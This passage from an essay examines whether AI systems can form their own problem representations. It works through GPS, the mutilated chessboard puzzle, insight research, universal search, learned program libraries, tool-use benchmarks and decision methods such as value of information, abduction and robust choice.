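A negotiator also has no complete list of possible moves. They can make an offer, bring in a mediator, leak a document or split the dispute in two, but nobody can list every option. Pfister and Jud's fifth premise is that most problems in the physical world and in human affairs are like this, so the solver must first create a representation, a step that ARC-AGI puzzles don't require.

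### What the General Problem Solver had to be told

The idea that solving a problem means combining operations goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research. In their account, a problem has a starting state, a goal state, and operations that turn one state into another. The states and operations make up a *problem space*, and solving the problem means finding a path through it. In 1957 they and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program based on this idea. It compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it could not apply that operation yet, it set a smaller goal of reaching a state where it could.

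One puzzle for such a program involves three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that holds two people. Wherever there are missionaries, the cannibals must not outnumber them. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists five things GPS needed before it could start. The right-hand column gives a version of each for this puzzle.

| What GPS needed | For the river puzzle |
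|---|---|
| A test for the goal | All six people are on the far bank |
| Terms for describing states | How many of each group are on the near bank, and where the boat is |
| Operations, with conditions for using them | Take one or two people across, if nobody ends up in danger |
| A list of differences to look for | People on the wrong bank; boat on the wrong bank |
| A table linking differences to operations | To get people across, row over; to get the boat back, row back |

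These terms allow only 32 descriptions of the river, 20 of which obey the safety rule, so a computer can search them all instantly. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings. The terms also limit which solutions the program can find. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, later remarked that a person given this puzzle might suggest walking upstream to a bridge. GPS could not propose this because nobody had given it a way to describe a bridge.

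Newell and Simon hoped that a few general strategies would explain much of human problem-solving. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, argues that their search for these strategies failed. Pfister and Jud's complaint is fair, at least for GPS, because people framed every problem for it.

### The mutilated chessboard

Sometimes a solver has every permitted move and still lacks the idea it needs. Suppose someone removes two opposite corner squares from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each covers two neighbouring squares? The philosopher Max Black published the puzzle in 1946, and McCarthy proposed it in 1964 as a hard test for programs that prove theorems.

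Trying out placements is hopeless by hand. Dominoes can cover an intact chessboard in almost 13 million ways. They cannot cover the damaged one at all, so a search has to go through a huge number of partial coverings before it can give up. A four-by-four board is small enough to check:

```
.  W  B  W
W  B  W  B
B  W  B  W
W  B  W  .
```

Dominoes can cover the top two rows in six ways if they may stick out into the third. None of these leaves a shape that more dominoes can fill, so the small board cannot be covered. Checking these six cases does not show whether the next larger board can be.

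A much shorter argument uses the letters. Each domino covers one W and one B, so seven dominoes would cover seven of each, but the board has eight of one and six of the other. The full-sized board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The same argument works for every board with an even number of rows and columns. The colours don't affect where a domino may go, and a solver given a plain board would have to invent them.

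Mathematicians can prove how much longer a solution must be without this idea. A *SAT solver* is a program that decides whether a list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once, such as "exactly one domino covers this square". Many solvers rely on a rule called resolution, which concludes "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) cites a proof that the length of any solution of the chessboard puzzle by resolution alone must grow exponentially with the size of the board. Short proofs become possible if the solver can also define new variables for facts that the original conditions don't mention.

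*Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) gives compact proofs of this kind for boards as large as 1,000 by 1,000. The proofs use arithmetic with remainders after division by three, which is enough to show the mismatch because 32 leaves a remainder of 2 and 30 leaves none.

This strongly supports Pfister and Jud's view that representation matters more than effort, because even the most ingenious use of resolution could not have made the proof short.

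### How people find the colours

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon's *In Search of Insight* (1990) is a study of how people solve the puzzle. One participant, a graduate student in chemical engineering, worked on it for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without finding the answer.

Kaplan and Simon prepared four boards: one blank, one with the usual colours, one with the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, and one with "bread" and "butter". People did best with bread and butter and worst with the blank board. The words make people think of pairs without changing the geometry. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* describes this as the "nothing special" view of insight, in which such problems differ from others only in that the space to search is huge or badly defined.

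People who solved the puzzle also tended to notice what stayed the same each time they failed. However they placed the dominoes, two squares of the same colour were left over. This pattern pointed to a better representation, so the failed placements were useful even though none came close to a solution. Pfister and Jud treat trialling and the creation of a representation as separate activities, but here trialling helped people create a representation.

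This explanation may not extend to all insight problems. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2003) point out in *What makes an insight problem?* that others may have no such pattern to notice. They studied a puzzle in which the solver has to rearrange six coins from two rows into a ring in three moves. Each move slides one coin to a place where it touches exactly two others. A computer listed all 7,426 permitted sequences, two of which produce the ring.

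A solver who tries to get as many coins into place as possible will begin with a move that puts five of the six on the ring, but this traps a coin that has to move later. The right first move leaves four coins in place, the same number as at the start, so it seems to achieve nothing. People's choices followed the pattern Chronicle and colleagues had predicted for solvers who judge each move by its immediate progress. These solvers were using a bad proxy score, not missing a concept. A computer that ignored the score would have found the ring at once.

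MacLellan (2011) combines the two explanations in *An Elaboration Account of Insight*. He argues that insight problems are hard because people's search is misguided, and that people overcome this by reformulating the problem, after which a good search is quick.

Knowledge can also make the right representation easier to find. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that chess experts did better than other people on the mutilated chessboard problem but had less of an "Aha!" experience.

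### Roitblat's claim

Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that no available computational method can solve insight problems, and uses the chessboard as his example. Until the solver has the right structure, he says, every attempt is wrong and there is no way to tell whether one is closer than another. He borrows Kaplan and Simon's image of someone looking for a diamond in a dark room, who can either grope along the floor or look for the light switch. Roitblat thinks current AI can do either but cannot change from one to the other unless its designers provided for both. A language model can repeat the argument about the chessboard's colours because people have published it, but he expects models to fail where nobody has published the insight.

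A standard algorithm solves the chessboard puzzle without any insight. It lays dominoes until it gets stuck, then picks an uncovered square and looks for a chain of changes. Moving one domino to cover that square uncovers another square, which a second domino can be moved to cover, and so on. If the chain reaches a second uncovered square, the board has room for one more domino. If no chain does, no better covering exists. The method works for any shape of board and takes a computer a fraction of a second. Roitblat could reasonably answer that the insight came from the person who recognised the puzzle as a matching problem.

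A more informative question is therefore whether an AI system can find a new representation by itself. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) asked an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write SAT solvers for 189 families of problems. For each family, the agent received 80% of the problems, wrote a solver from scratch, measured its speed, and revised it. They tested the solver on the other 20%, which the agent had not seen. A solver cost $37 on average and took about an hour and a half to produce. Including the time to check the answers, the new solvers were on average about five times as fast as the best of four past competition winners for each family.

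Many of the solvers abandoned the usual methods. A SAT problem is a long list of conditions on numbered variables, with no indication of what the variables stand for. One solver recognised that such a list described rooks on a chessboard, and proved the problem impossible because it required more rooks than the board's rows could hold. This argument is much like counting the colours under the dominoes. Nobody had built that change of method into the agent, which is hard to reconcile with Roitblat's claim about the light switch.

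But this test does not refute his prediction about unpublished insights. Counting objects and places is a textbook argument, the problems come from a public collection, and Green and colleagues note that language models have learned from decades of writing about SAT. The agent recognized an old idea in an unfamiliar form, and the chess experts probably did something similar. The three conjectures that Nie and colleagues' method helped to settle are better evidence against him, since nobody had published the answers. However, it is unclear how much any of the proofs depended on a new way of seeing the problem.

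Roitblat also warns that a system's success on a test doesn't reveal how it succeeded. That is true in general, but it is less of a problem here because anyone can read the solver's code and see that it counts rooks. The code doesn't show how the agent came to write it.

Every answer in these experiments could be checked. A satisfying assignment is easy to test, and a small verified program can confirm a proof that none exists. Green and colleagues list such a check and a measurable goal among the conditions for their approach. The agent could tell that a representation was useful when its solver became faster without giving wrong answers.

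### The architect's memory

Roitblat takes his definition of a well-structured problem from Simon, who used it to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Simon argued that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones, and that solving ill-structured ones needs no new type of mechanism.

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. At the start, the architect has no definite test of a good design and no complete list of possible structures or materials (Simon's materials include ice and camel's hides). The architect doesn't need a complete list, because the task brings some questions to mind, such as the size of the house and the shape of the plot, and settling those brings up others. For the heating, the architect remembers or looks up the lowest outside temperature to expect and the rate at which the walls lose heat, and can then choose a boiler by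 an ordinary calculation.

In Simon's account, the solver always works on a small, well-structured problem, while a second process keeps changing that problem by recalling new goals, limits and options. He thought GPS combined with a good memory could do this, but acknowledged that the programs of 1973 lacked such a memory. Language models now have roughly the kind he described. When asked why employees are leaving, a model can produce pay, workload, promotion and bad managers as possible reasons without being given a list.

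Simon accepted part of Pfister and Jud's point half a century before they made it. He wrote that people spend much of their effort structuring a problem and only a fraction solving the structured problem. He even suggested that nearly all well-structured problems are ill-structured ones that somebody has prepared for a solver. Even in chess, which seems well structured, players cannot calculate the best move, so they have to rely on approximate judgments and reconsider after each reply. If nearly all problems are like this, the fifth premise is true of nearly all of them, including those that computers already handle well.

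The architect's method has weaknesses, some of which Simon described himself. Solving one part may undo another, and the architect may forget an early requirement before the house is finished. The order of work also affects the result, since an architect who starts with the façade will produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Simon also warned that solvers tend to fit new information into the categories they already have. If employees are leaving because of their manager, the manager may study pay and workload competently and never think of the real cause.

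### Operations for every procedure

A second reply to the fifth premise, which doesn't depend on memory, is that a system with a general programming language already has a complete set of operations, because such a language can express every procedure a computer can carry out. The rook-counting solver, the matching algorithm and all the grid rules in ARC-AGI are combinations of the same few instructions. Similarly, anything a robot's arm can do with an object is a sequence of joint movements.

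If the premise means that no suitable operations exist, it is false for any problem that a program or robot could solve. It has to mean that the right combination of operations takes too much search to find.

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method, now known as universal search, that makes this cost explicit. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks every answer they produce. Shorter programs get more of the computer's time. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a share of 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves its share. If some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, the search will find the solution within roughly

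2^ℓ × t

steps, plus the time for checking. Nobody has to know in advance which program it is or what operations it uses. For any particular program, the factor 2^ℓ stays the same however hard the problems get, so in a theoretical sense the method is nearly as fast as the best possible one. In practice the factor is ruinous. The table assumes a computer that tries a billion programs per second.

| Length of program | Programs to try | Time |
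|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 0.001 seconds |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, and very few useful programs are that short. A robot can have even more possibilities to search. An arm with seven joints, each of which can turn either way or stay still, has 2,187 possible movements at every moment and about 10^167 possible sequences of fifty movements.

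Universal search also needs a check that almost never accepts a wrong answer, because right answers are so rare. If one candidate in 2^100 is right, the check can accept at most about one wrong candidate in 2^100 if even half of the accepted answers are to be right. A complete set of operations therefore doesn't help the manager, who can't tell good answers from bad ones reliably enough to search this way.

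### How much learning shortens the search

Learned knowledge reduces both problems. If a model has learned to propose the right program with probability q, the search takes about 1/q attempts on average. When q is one in a million, a search that would have taken 2^100 attempts takes about 2^20, so the learned knowledge saves 80 bits of search. The check can also be far weaker, because it only has to reject about a million wrong candidates for each right one.

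A language model can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find a working program. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved a quarter of the ARC-AGI puzzles by writing programs, with 6,000 attempts per puzzle, which is between 2^12 and 2^13. A working program for such a puzzle may be several hundred characters long, or thousands of bits. Many different programs solve the same puzzle, so a blind search would not need the full 2^ℓ attempts for a program of ℓ bits, but it would still have no realistic chance of finding one.

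A system can also shorten the search by saving useful combinations as new operations. Suppose a language has 32 operations and a solution takes 20 steps. There are 32^20, or 2^100, candidates of that length. If the system adds 32 five-step combinations learned from earlier problems, and the solution consists of four of them, there are 64^4 candidates to try. That is about 17 million, which a computer testing a billion per second can search in 0.017 seconds.

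The saving depends on learning the right combinations. If none of the new ones helps with the next problem, the solution still takes 20 steps, but each step now has 64 choices. The search then takes 2^120 attempts, about a million times as many as before. This is a small example of the problem with built-in assumptions that the No Free Lunch theorem describes.

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2020, builds such a library automatically. It works in a repeating cycle:

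1. It searches for programs that solve a set of problems, using its current operations.
2. It looks for pieces that occur in several solutions, and keeps a piece if defining it once makes the solutions and the library shorter overall.
3. It trains a neural network to guess which operations a problem needs, partly on problems it has invented from its own library.

If a five-step piece occurs in ten solutions, writing it out each time takes 50 steps, while defining it once and calling it ten times takes 15. DreamCoder used basic list operations to build a piece that finds the largest number, then used that piece to build another that finds the second or third largest. It then sorted a list by finding the largest number, the next largest and so on. Finding a way to sort directly from the basic operations would have been practically impossible.

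This is a clear example of a system that creates operations instead of receiving them, but its designers still supplied the basic operations and a collection of related problems, some of them easy enough to solve at the start. The system could also check every solution. E. Pang's entry to the ARC Prize, which builds a library of Python programs, had similar advantages. A solver that is given only one problem of a kind has no earlier solutions to learn from.

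This makes Pfister and Jud's fifth premise hard to reconcile with their definition of intelligence, which credits agents for reaching goals with little knowledge. They want to test agents in simulated worlds so strange that even a human understanding of causes might do harm, such as a gas planet in four dimensions. The less an agent knows about such a world, the closer its search comes to Levin's. They let the agent assume that the world has some regularities, but that assumption alone rules out few programs. In the examples above, however, most of the saving came from knowledge.

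People also rely on knowledge they did not work out themselves. The chess experts did well on the mutilated board because they had spent years looking at chessboards, and it would be odd to say that they needed less intelligence than the chemical engineer who failed.

### Unusual uses for ordinary objects

In physical problems the missing operation is often a new use for a familiar object. The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. When Robert Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952, 86% of the people given an empty box solved the problem, compared with 41% of those whose box held some of the materials. Seeing the box as a container made it harder to see it as a shelf, an effect psychologists call functional fixedness.

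*Search and insight processes in card sorting games* describes Ohlsson's representational change theory, which explains such failures. According to the theory, earlier knowledge leads people to impose limits that are not part of the problem, and they succeed once they drop them. The theory extends Newell and Simon's account, because dropping a limit enlarges the problem space.

No list could contain every use of a box, which can be a shelf, a scoop, a drum, a ruler or fuel for a fire. But a solver does not need such a list if it can search for objects by their properties. For example, it can look for something flat and light that a tack can go through, and a box will match whatever people normally use it for. In this sense, the solver gets the operations in a physical problem from knowing what objects are like.

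Language models are trained on a great deal of text about objects but have no experience of handling them. The 2023 MacGyver benchmark tested whether this is enough to solve more than 1,600 everyday problems that require an unusual use of some object. People did well on familiar situations and badly where they lacked specialised knowledge. The language models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible actions. They generated plenty of candidate uses, and their main difficulty was telling which would work. Asking a model to review its plan step by step improved the results.

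In the same year, a system called RoboTool used GPT-4 to plan for real robots. In one test, a four-legged robot had to cross a gap between two sofas, and it pushed a surfboard into place and walked over it. People had written the skills the robot used, such as moving to a position or pushing an object, but GPT-4 made the plan, and no one had listed "bridge" as a use for the surfboard.

Both results are from 2023, and language models have improved so much since then that the MacGyver failures are a poor guide to what a current model would propose. Even if a model proposes a good plan for using a new object, a robot could fail to carry it out. The robot that Google DeepMind tested in 2025, for example, reached for a familiar banana when told to pick up an unfamiliar brush.

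But this kind of improvisation is usually easy to test. If the candle falls off the wall, the solver knows within seconds that the idea was bad and can try something else.

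## What could take the place of search

A solver whose candle falls has lost a minute, but the manager whose employees keep leaving may get only one attempt a year, with no list of remedies and no way to test one in advance. Pfister and Jud call for new approaches to problems like the manager's but say little about what those approaches would be. They expect progress to come from better algorithms rather than more data or computing power, and they suggest looking at abstraction and reasoning.

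### What a substitute would have to do

A substitute for search would have to form its own representation of the problem, because nobody supplies one, and then be right within a few attempts. The table shows how likely each attempt must be to work for a 90% chance that at least one does, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that each attempt must have of working |
|---|---|
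| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% |

A system that can make 1,000 attempts can succeed even if almost all of its candidates fail, but a system limited to three attempts needs candidates that work more often than not.

These figures assume that the solver learns nothing from its failures. A lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 10,000 possible combinations. If a wrong combination only fails to open the lock, the owner has to try about 5,000 on average. If the lock also shows which dials are right, ten tries are always enough. A solver with few attempts therefore needs to learn as much as possible from each failure.

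A solver also needs to detect when its predictions are unreliable. Suppose it is right 90% of the time in familiar situations and 50% of the time in unfamiliar ones. If it can tell the two apart, it can act in the familiar situations and gather more evidence in the unfamiliar ones, instead of relying equally on all its predictions. Because even a good solver is sometimes wrong, it must also keep its mistakes from causing damage it cannot repair.

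### Acting to learn

Sometimes the best action is one that provides information. Suppose one option pays a sure 60, and another pays either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The risky option is worth 50 on average, so someone who wants the highest average payment takes the 60. If a perfect test can show in advance whether the risky option will pay, the person gets 100 half the time and takes the 60 otherwise. The average rises from 60 to 80, so the test is worth 20. Decision theorists call this gain the *value of information*.

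An imperfect test is worth less. Suppose it predicts the risky option's outcome correctly with probability a, whether that outcome is good or bad. After a favourable result, the risky option is worth 100a. The test is then worth 50a − 30, or nothing if that is negative.

| How often the test is right | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 5 |
| 80% | 10 |
| 90% | 15 |
| 100% | 20 |

A test that is right 60% of the time provides some information, but it is useless here because it never gives the person a reason to change their choice.

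Trying the risky option can itself be the test if the same choice will come up again. Suppose the safe option pays 60, and the risky option is equally likely to be one that always pays 100 or one that never pays anything. If the choice comes up twice, taking the safe option both times yields 120. Trying the risky option first yields 50 on average, then 80 on average from the second choice, for a total of 130. The risky option is therefore the better first choice if the choice will come up twice, but not if it will come up only once. This is one reason that problems which never recur are so hard. The solver bears the whole loss from a failed experiment and has no later decision in which to use the result.

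When trials are scarce, the solver should choose tests whose results are hard to predict. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed rating an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose the manager thinks that pay, long commutes, workload and bad supervisors are equally likely to be the reason people leave. A reliable test that could only confirm or rule out pay would provide 0.81 bits of information on average. Checking whether the departures cluster in certain teams would provide a full bit if workload and supervisors differ between teams while pay and commutes don't. The second check also needs no new data, since the company already has the records.

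A better experimental design can also get more information from the same number of trials. Suppose the manager has eight offices and three ideas: raise pay, cut hours and train supervisors. The obvious design tries each idea in two offices and leaves two unchanged, so it tests each idea by comparing two offices with two others. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended trying the ideas in combination. Three ideas have eight possible combinations, one for each office, so each idea is present in four offices and absent in four. The obvious design would need sixteen offices to be as precise, provided that the effect of each idea doesn't depend on the others.

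A test can also leave a solver less certain. Liew built an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that explores a game and tries to disprove its best theory with one to three moves before making a plan. In one game, its measured uncertainty more than doubled after the first exploratory move. The measurement is crude, because it depends on how much text a small language model writes about what is still unknown. But such a rise can be a sign of progress, as when someone goes from 90% sure of a wrong theory to 50% sure.

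Acting to learn works badly for the peace negotiator, because the other side can treat an experimental offer as a real one. Better experiments also can't remove a second weakness, which is that a solver can only work out the value of a test for the explanations it has thought of. If people are leaving because of a rumour that the company will close, none of the manager's three ideas addresses the cause, and the calculation won't reveal this.

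### Inferring causes from few observations

A solver can sometimes identify a cause without an experiment if it has a suitable comparison. Suppose a company raised pay in one of its two offices. Departures fell from 20 to 14 in that office and from 18 to 15 in the other. Three fewer people left even where nobody got a raise, so the best estimate is that the raise kept three people rather than six. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that departures would have changed by the same amount in both offices without the raise, which nobody can check directly.

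This method estimates the effect of a cause that somebody already suspects. To find an unsuspected cause, the solver needs *abduction*, which means reasoning from a fact to something that would explain it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce said, roughly, that if we observe something surprising, and it would be expected if a certain hypothesis were true, then we have some reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Many philosophers now use the word for *inference to the best explanation*, which means comparing several hypotheses and accepting the best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that people often reason this way, but they disagree about its exact form and whether it is justified.

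Before he wrote about o3, Pfister distinguished three types of abduction in *Towards a theory of abduction based on conditionals* (2022). A reasoner may pick a known rule, as a doctor does when recognising measles from a rash. They may connect two known things for the first time, such as a common medicine and the same rash. Or they may propose a cause nobody has yet described, as biologists did when they explained inherited traits by unknown particles in cells. The third type is the most relevant here because it adds something new to the representation.

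Pfister's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who investigated childbed fever in Vienna in the 1840s. One clinic of the maternity hospital had far more cases than the other. Semmelweis considered several possible causes, including the position in which women gave birth, rough examinations, and the effect of seeing a priest arrive to give the last rites. Then a knife pricked one of his colleagues during an autopsy, and the colleague died with the symptoms of childbed fever. Semmelweis inferred that the knife had carried particles from the corpse into his colleague, and that the doctors, who also performed autopsies, were carrying the same particles to the women on their hands. He confirmed this with changes at the clinic and experiments on animals.

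The philosopher Peter Lipton used the Semmelweis case to show how comparing similar situations can lead to the best explanation. Pfister disagrees, because the two clinics differed in many ways and comparing them did not reveal which difference mattered. The decisive clue came from an accident and an analogy. The comparison even misled Semmelweis at one point. Women in neighbouring beds often fell ill together in the worse clinic, but cases in the other were scattered, and he concluded from the scattered cases that the fever was not contagious.

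Semmelweis considered only a few of the possible causes, so his medical knowledge must have ruled out most of the others before he thought of them. This is much more efficient than massive trialling. However, Pfister also writes that Semmelweis developed and tested one hypothesis after another for three years. His method was therefore still generate-and-test, but it relied on medical knowledge instead of a large computing budget.

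Abduction fails when the true explanation is not among those the reasoner has considered, which philosophers call the problem of the *bad lot*. The best of five explanations may still be poor, and comparing it with the other four won't show this. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that the objection refutes only badly formulated versions of inference to the best explanation. A more careful version could let the reasoner accept none of the five. That would protect the manager from false confidence but would not reveal the rumour.

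Simplicity and breadth are also weak evidence that an explanation is true. Darwin's theory of heredity explained a great deal, but biologists rejected it because it lacked experimental support. Pfister takes seriously the view that such virtues are reasons to investigate a hypothesis rather than to believe it. Peirce recommended first testing the hypothesis that is easiest to refute if it is false, even if another is more likely. This is good advice when tests take a lot of time or money, and it fits the value-of-information calculation, in which a test is worth more when its result could change what someone does.

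It is less clear how to build a machine that reasons this way. Peirce attributed people's ability to find a good hypothesis in a few guesses to instinct, which engineers can't implement. *Towards a Conditional Theory of Abduction as a Foundation for Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister, 2025) lays some of the groundwork but states that it doesn't fully work out the implementation. Language models can already suggest causes for a problem. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) calls this *weak abduction* and distinguishes it from *strong abduction*, which is choosing the explanation most likely to be true and may require further evidence. The manager has plenty of suggestions but no good way to choose among them.

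### Choosing so that mistakes are survivable

A solver that can't avoid mistakes can try to make them small. The political scientist Charles Lindblom recommended this in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Textbooks told officials to state their goals, list every possible policy and compare all the consequences. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complex problem, and that good officials compared a few policies that differed slightly from the current one. Experience with similar steps helps them predict the results of the next one. They can check earlier predictions at each step and often correct an error quickly.

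Suppose a company stakes everything on a plan that has a 20% chance of ruining it, and does this five times. Its chance of surviving is only 33%. If it instead risks a tenth of what it has each time, it still has 59% of its resources after five failures in a row.

Small steps don't work when the benefit comes only from a complete change. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, and it could not have tested the change by moving a tenth of the traffic first. In 1964 the policy scientist Yehezkel Dror argued more broadly against Lindblom's method, saying that it suits societies whose present policies are fairly satisfactory and whose problems change slowly. If the current policy is disastrous, a slightly different one will probably be disastrous too.

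Another way to survive mistakes is to choose an option that works acceptably well whichever assumption turns out to be true. The table gives invented figures for how many employees each policy would keep.

| | Pay is the cause | Workload is the cause | Supervisors are the cause | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise pay | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Hire more staff | 1 | 9 | 2 | 4.0 | 1 |
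| Train supervisors | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Do a little of each | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 3 |

Doing a little of each keeps the fewest people on average if the three causes are equally likely, but it is the only policy that keeps at least three in every case. A manager who can't say how likely the causes are might reasonably prefer it.

Researchers at RAND developed this idea into a method called robust decision making. A computer runs each proposed policy through thousands of possible futures and looks for the conditions under which it fails. The planners then revise the policy and repeat the process. The method uses a great deal of search, but to look for weaknesses in a plan. No one has to know which future will happen, so the final answer doesn't need to be checked in advance.

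Choosing a robust policy requires a list of futures that includes the important ones. In the table, all four policies could fail if the real cause is the rumour. Robust choices can also be too cautious. A patient who will die without treatment may be right to choose a dangerous operation over mild remedies that never do much harm or good.

### Imagining first, then trying

People solve many unfamiliar physical problems by combining what they know with a little imagination and a few attempts. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) measured this in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, using a computer game called Virtual Tools. Each level shows a two-dimensional scene with blocks, ramps or containers. The player has to get a red object into a green area by choosing one of three oddly shaped tools and placing it somewhere in the scene.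 Gravity then acts on the scene, and the player cannot intervene. If the attempt fails, the player resets the scene and tries again.

In the main experiment, 94 people each played 14 of 20 levels, with two minutes per level. They solved 81% of the levels on average and made about 4.5 attempts at each. On the hardest level, 69% failed. Some people had the right idea at once and only needed to adjust the tool's position. Others started with a poor idea and then found a better one.

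Allen and colleagues wrote a program that plays in a similar way:

1. It picks an object that can move and considers placing a tool just above or below it.
2. It imagines the result four times in a physics simulator that makes random errors in how objects collide.
3. It scores the idea by how much closer the red object gets to the green area than it would with no tool.
4. It carries out the idea if the average score is high enough. After about five unconvincing ideas, it tries the best of them anyway.
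5. It uses the results of imagined and real attempts to propose better positions.

The program needed 4.24 attempts per level on average, compared with 4.48 for people. Mostly the same levels were hard for both, and the correlation between their success rates was 0.86. On ten new levels, with 50 new players and no adjustments to the program, the correlation was 0.95.

Allen and colleagues also removed parts of the program to see which mattered. On the original levels, the program matched people less well without its starting assumptions about where to place tools, without the simulator, or without learning from attempts. On the new levels, removing the learning no longer made a clear difference. Another program, which had no simulator but had practised on 4,500 randomly generated levels, did barely better than chance. In this game, a rough idea of physics was far more useful than a lot of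 practice without one. A version that adjusted its physics as it played did no better than one that didn't, so the program could match people without learning new physics during the game.

Allen and colleagues use extra levels to illustrate two ways the program falls short of people. In the first level, a tool fits suspiciously well into a hole. Many people notice this quickly, but the program cannot detect it without a simulation and solves the level only 10% of the time. In the second, the player should first launch a ball over a barrier. The program solves this level 8% of the time because it keeps trying to push a different ball closer to the goal, whereas people can work backwards from a goal and set themselves an intermediate one. But people's knowledge can also mislead them. In a level where the player has to tip a ball out of a container, many people tried to knock the container over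 from above, while the program quickly found the easier solution of placing a tool underneath.

Virtual Tools is easier than many practical problems because players can reset it without penalty and see exactly how an attempt failed. The experiments show how people can manage with few attempts, but they don't show what people would do if they had only one.

*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reported that nobody had yet proposed a machine-learning solution to the game, and nobody seems to have published a score for a current language model. Tests of related abilities have had mixed results. In *DeepPHY* (2025), which used games such as pool and Angry Birds, most models that could interpret images did no better than a simple baseline, and even the best were far behind people. *PhysToolBench* (2025) tests whether models can choose the best of several similar tools and tell whether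 a tool is fit to use. It describes a deep understanding of tools as arguably a precondition for AGI.

In the more recent *ToolDex* (2026), models had to list the tools that could do a job, and an answer counted as correct if the list included the one a person had used. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached 80%. This scoring favors models that list many tools and penalizes those that suggest a good alternative instead of the tool the person used. When Astra marked where the tool was in the picture, its box overlapped with the correct one by 89%, far more than any other model's. However, someone playing Virtual Tools also has to predict what will happen after letting go of the tool.

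### The objection that everything is search

All of these methods still involve trying things out. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that this is unavoidable. He thought that every real gain in knowledge requires a way to produce variations, select among them, and preserve the ones selected. By "blind" he meant that a thinker who goes beyond what is already known can't tell in advance which idea will succeed, not that all ideas are equally likely to.

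Campbell recognised that people and animals seldom try everything out physically. An animal that can't sense things at a distance finds its way around an obstacle by bumping into it. A bat sends out sounds and learns from the echoes where it would have bumped into something. Campbell regarded both echolocation and thought as substitutes for physical trials. He argued that such substitutes contain knowledge that earlier trial and error produced, through evolution or experience.

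The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975). The law of effect is the principle that animals repeat actions that have been rewarded. Dennett suggested that a brain can apply a version of it internally, by generating possible actions and selecting among them before the animal moves. His more general reason was that an explanation of intelligence that relies on an intelligent part inside the brain explains nothing until that part is explained too. The explanation must eventually reach a process that requires no intelligence, and generating and testing is a good candidate.

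The sources on abduction and tool use fit this account well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes abduction as observing something, generating hypotheses, judging how plausible they are and selecting the best. Allen and colleagues say that Newell and Simon's theory of problem-solving as search inspired their program.

One could answer that many problems can be solved without trial and error. Someone who knows long division can divide 4,212 by 12 without guessing. Campbell would reply that people discovered the method by trial and error long ago and have taught it ever since. That may be true, but if a search that ended centuries ago counts, his claim no longer shows that a system needs to search while it is answering. What Pfister and Jud call a skill would also be a result of search, and they could accept this without changing their argument.

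Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more practical case for search in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helped at first, but that these systems later lost to simpler methods that used more computation. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could make use of unlimited computation.

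Sutton partly agrees with Pfister and Jud, since he wanted systems that make discoveries as people do, not systems "which contain what we have discovered". But his examples don't settle the disagreement about search. Chess and Go have exact rules and clear results, so a computer can play any number of games. Speech and vision researchers had large collections of recordings and pictures with known answers. In diplomacy, neither kind of evidence is plentiful. Learning may work in more fields than search, because a system can learn from records of people's attempts without making its own.

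So the four approaches don't eliminate search. They mostly supply things that search needs and that the problem doesn't provide.

| | What it supplies | Where generating and testing remains |
|---|---|---|
| Acting to learn | Evidence about which candidates are bad | Choosing among possible experiments |
| Inferring causes | New candidates and reasons to prefer some | Testing hypotheses one after another |
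| Small steps and robust choices | Protection when a candidate is wrong | Each step is a trial; planners test policies in imagined futures |
| Imagining, then trying | Good first ideas and a rough test of them | Imagined placements, then real ones |

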